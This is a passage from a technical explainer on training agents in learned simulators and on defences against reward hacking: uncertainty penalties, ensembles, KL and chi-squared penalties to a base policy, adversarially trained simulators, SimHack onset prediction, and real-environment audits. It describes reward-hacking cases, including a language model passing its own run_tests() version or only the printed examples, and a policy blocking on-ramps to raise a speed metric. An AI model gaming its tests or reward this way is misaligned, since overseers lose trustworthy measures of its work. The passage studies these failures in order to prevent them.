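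Halting also has to earn less reward than continuing. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule in which the final state receives zero reward. This works if continuing usually earns positive reward. But if the expected total from continuing is negative, ending the attempt becomes the better option, as it did in one of Singh's walking experiments.

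*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both original methods assume a known reward function, so they address transition error but not reward error. If the airline's scorer rewards a cancellation that the customer never confirmed, the methods may apply no penalty, because the simulator's uncertainty can be low for every response.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on recordings of three simulated robots, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The penalty raised the average score in 11 of 12 comparisons with a very similar method that lacked it, though results varied widely between runs. It also helped when the robots had to do something new. When one robot had to jump but its recordings showed only running, the best recorded attempt earned 1,809 points, training without the penalty reached 2,971 and training with it reached 4,017.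 The weakest results came from recordings with little variety. On one such set, the method scored 17.8, compared with 81.3 for a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adds the same kind of penalty to a simulator of the type Singh audited, and reports success on real robots. The penalty mainly requires extra computation, because the developer trains several predictors instead of one.

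### When an ensemble is confidently wrong

This depends on u being large wherever the simulator is wrong. Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts the next state and a margin of error for that prediction, and use the largest margin as u. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble does not catch mistakes that all its members share. If their training data contains no falls, for example, they may all predict that a robot stays upright. Singh's rebuilt simulator, which penalized disagreement among its five output heads, ran this risk because it was trained on a recording without falls.

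For a language-model simulator, one could sample several responses to the same tool call and penalise disagreement, but this would miss errors the model makes consistently. If a model with no seat table confirms a booking on a full flight 95% of the time, five samples would all confirm it 77% of the time, and the false confirmation would carry no penalty. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Three models in EnvSimBench rejected valid latitudes, so an ensemble of them would have agreed on a rule that didn't exist.

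### Staying close to a trusted policy

A developer can also limit how far the policy moves from one whose behaviour is acceptable, without estimating where the errors are. The usual method is a KL penalty, which subtracts

λ · E[ Σ γ^t · KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_base(·|s_t) ) ]

from the proxy reward. In every state that the new policy π visits, it compares the probabilities of the possible actions with those under the trusted *base policy* π_base. This is cheap because it needs only the two models' own probabilities.

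Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that comparing a policy's actions with those of the base policy isn't enough to limit exploitation. In one of their tests, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences from the base policy in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

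Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earns. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave as they do under human drivers. A policy trained on average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

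Let c be that correlation, and let μ_π(s, a) be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that policy π spends taking action a in state s. The chi-squared divergence from the base policy is

χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) ] − 1

If gains in average reward are measured in standard deviations of the step rewards under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²) )

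With c = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. The bound also requires that the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does.

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence rises much more than KL divergence when training makes a rare behaviour common. Suppose the base policy spends 0.1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends 10% there, with the rest of its time divided in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then about 0.37 and χ² is about 9.8. If the base policy had spent only 0.001% of its time there, KL would be about 0.83 and χ² about 1,000.

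Nobody can calculate these shares directly for a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from those of the base policy, and use that network's output to set the penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
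|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty did better than the usual KL penalty in all five environments, though its lead on the chatbot was smaller than the variation between runs. It closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A KL penalty on visited states did best in the pandemic task and was nearly as good as chi-squared in the glucose task. The results are therefore stronger evidence for basing the penalty on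 visited states than for choosing chi-squared over KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for each method and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose this way. The theoretically recommended strength is σ·√(1 − c²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, but estimating c also requires some true rewards.

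These experiments tested each policy in the environment where it was trained, so they concern reward error. Staying close to the base policy should also reduce transition error if the simulator learned from that policy's attempts. For a chatbot that writes one response, penalising actions and penalising visited states are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or work over many turns, but they didn't test such agents.

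### Training the simulator against the policy

Both approaches limit what the policy can learn. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead try to remove the simulator errors that a policy could exploit. Their objective is

min over simulators T′ of ( max over policies π of | J_T(π) − J_T′(π) | )

The simulator is trained to reduce the largest gap between simulated and real reward that an adversarial policy can find. The objective doesn't include average prediction accuracy, so the simulator doesn't have to model details that never affect the reward.

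Searching over all policies is too expensive, so the practical version trains a *critic*, a network that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones. Let D be the average distance between the two over the training data, and let L limit how quickly the value of a state can change as the state changes. Then no policy's simulated and real totals differ by more than

γ · L · κ · D

Here κ measures how poorly the data cover what policies might do. If bookings on full flights make up 0.1% of the data and some policy spends 20% of its steps on them, κ is at least 200, so the bound can be useless even when D is small.

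To improve coverage, Dann and colleagues train a second policy in the real environment and reward it for reaching states where the simulator predicts badly. They add the new data to the simulator's training set, use the critic to find the remaining errors, and repeat the cycle. They prove that the largest gap is at most γ·L times the most prediction error any policy can collect this way.

This is only an upper bound, and it counts errors that don't matter. Dann and colleagues give the example of a background television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static is perfect under the original objective, but the critic would still detect a difference, and the data-collecting policy could earn reward by returning to the television. They acknowledge that with the critic, the method focuses less on exploitable errors.

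In tests on five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive situations, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. But the ordinary simulator learned only from an initial data set that under-represented those situations, while the new method could collect more data on them. The improvement may therefore come from the extra data rather than the new objective.

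In a second test, Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million steps in the original environment, itself a physics simulator, then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. On four tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, policies from the new method's simulators came close to the best possible reward. The ordinary simulators, whose data came from an agent pursuing the task reward, produced useful policies on only one task.

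The million steps are the main drawback. The ordinary method's data-collecting agent was already training on the task in the original environment, so a developer who needs only one policy might keep that agent. A robust simulator is more useful if many later policies will train in it. The method also requires testing for the simulator's mistakes in the real environment, which at the airline could mean repeatedly trying to book full flights on the live system. Dann and colleagues leave for future work both language models and settings where developers can't choose which data to collect.

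### Renewing the simulator with real data

A less aggressive option is to keep collecting real data from the policy as it trains. The survey of text-based simulators by Li and colleagues describes several ways to use this data. In SPA, for example, the agent practises in the real environment, and actual observations replace the states the model predicted. This corrects transition errors on the paths the agent takes.

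DynaWeb, a system for training web agents, learns from transitions that agents recorded in the target environment. Its world model predicts only what an action changes on a page, and the system applies that change to an outline of the current page. The rest of the page stays exactly as it was, so the model can't corrupt it by accident. But if the model overlooks a change, such as an item disappearing from a basket, the old information also stays. (Li and colleagues place WebEvolver in the same category, web simulators that represent pages in a structured form.)

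Data from a single round of collection go out of date as the policy changes. If the policy has begun to exploit a fault in 5% of its attempts, about 60 new real attempts would include at least one such case with 95% probability (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%), but recordings from before the policy found the fault might include none. The new data also have to be used to correct whichever component is wrong. DreamGym used its 5,000 added real transitions to train the policy, not the simulator. RLAnything updated its reward model alongside the policy but kept the original desktop applications.

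Retraining a simulator can also make it worse for training policies. After fine-tuning, most of Singh's simulators no longer produced policies that could walk, even though the simulators' short-term predictions had improved. A developer therefore has to test each updated simulator by training a policy in it, which adds to the cost of the data.

### Predicting when reward hacking will begin

Sometimes developers know about a loophole but can't close every instance of it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts, before the expensive training run starts, when a known type of reward hacking will become common. The paper defines the *onset* of that hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

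The experiments use programming problems with two loopholes. In one, the task mentions a test function called `run_tests()` without showing it, and the scorer accepts a solution that passes a version the model wrote. In the other, the scorer accepts code that passes only the examples printed in the problem. Hidden tests help label each attempt as correct, a hack or neither.

For each problem, SimHack tracks three probabilities, one for each label, instead of simulating the code or the model's parameters. It repeatedly samples a group of attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to which attempts earned above-average reward. Success or hacking on one problem can also change the probabilities for others, by amounts taken from earlier training runs with a smaller model. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onset steps.

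Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then used it to predict the results of eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The set-ups varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
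| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight set-ups, probably because hacking never became dominant there and the study records the last training step as the onset in such cases. SimHack's average error is 12.9% without that set-up. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached onset, which is a more cautious prediction. All eight set-ups used the `run_tests()` loophole.

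Deng and colleagues don't report how often SimHack predicts an onset in a run that stays clean. Measuring this false-alarm rate would take many clean runs. The set-up with zero error may be one correct prediction of no onset, but one case isn't enough to estimate the rate. A developer therefore can't tell how often SimHack would lead them to abandon a safe training plan.

The predictions were still useful for comparing plans. Deng and colleagues designed four problem orders and selected them with SimHack. Compared with four ordinary orders, these delayed the onset by an average of 96.6%, and accuracy without hacking before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The onset came earlier when easy problems were first than it did with many other orders. Sampling more attempts per problem also made it come earlier, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack that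 GRPO can reinforce. But models that hacked more often before training didn't always reach the onset sooner.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so SimHack uses less compute once a developer wants to compare about three set-ups. It addresses only reward errors that someone has already identified and can detect automatically. It also delays hacking without removing the loophole, so hacking could still begin in a longer run.

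### Auditing the policy in the real environment

A direct check is to run the current policy on randomly chosen real tasks and have a reliable grader determine which attempts succeeded. For a true success rate p, the number of independent attempts needed to estimate it within a margin m at 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so assuming this value gives a large enough sample when p is unknown. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, which rounds up to 385 attempts. Halving the margin requires four times as many attempts.

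The attempts have to be independent. Five attempts at each of 77 tasks make 385 attempts, but if the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a given task, they contain little more information than 77 single attempts, and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The tasks also have to resemble the agent's future work, because a random sample of easy tasks only measures performance on easy tasks.

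An audit covers both transition error and reward error, provided that its grader doesn't share the training scorer's faults. Rerunning the airline's database rule on the live system would still miss an unconfirmed cancellation, so someone has to read the conversation or ask the customer. In many settings, the main drawbacks of an audit are therefore the human time it takes and the consequences of any failures on real accounts. Tests with other simulated users take less human time and can screen policies between audits, but those users may behave too much like the training simulator.

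An audit result applies only to the policy tested. In the earlier example of the two airline policies, where real success fell as the training score rose, an audit at the start would have been accurate but soon out of date. Auditing ten checkpoints takes 3,850 attempts. Estimating the difference between two checkpoints' success rates to within 5 points takes about 770 attempts per checkpoint, rather than the 385 given by the basic formula.

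Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit result also biases its measured success rate upward. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, the highest of their ten results can average about 54% by chance. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs another audit on new tasks before anyone relies on its success rate.

Even a good audit can miss rare failures. If none of 385 attempts includes a harmful action, such as deleting a customer's account, the true rate could still be as high as almost 0.8% at 95% confidence. At 10,000 attempts a day, that rate would produce nearly 80 such actions.
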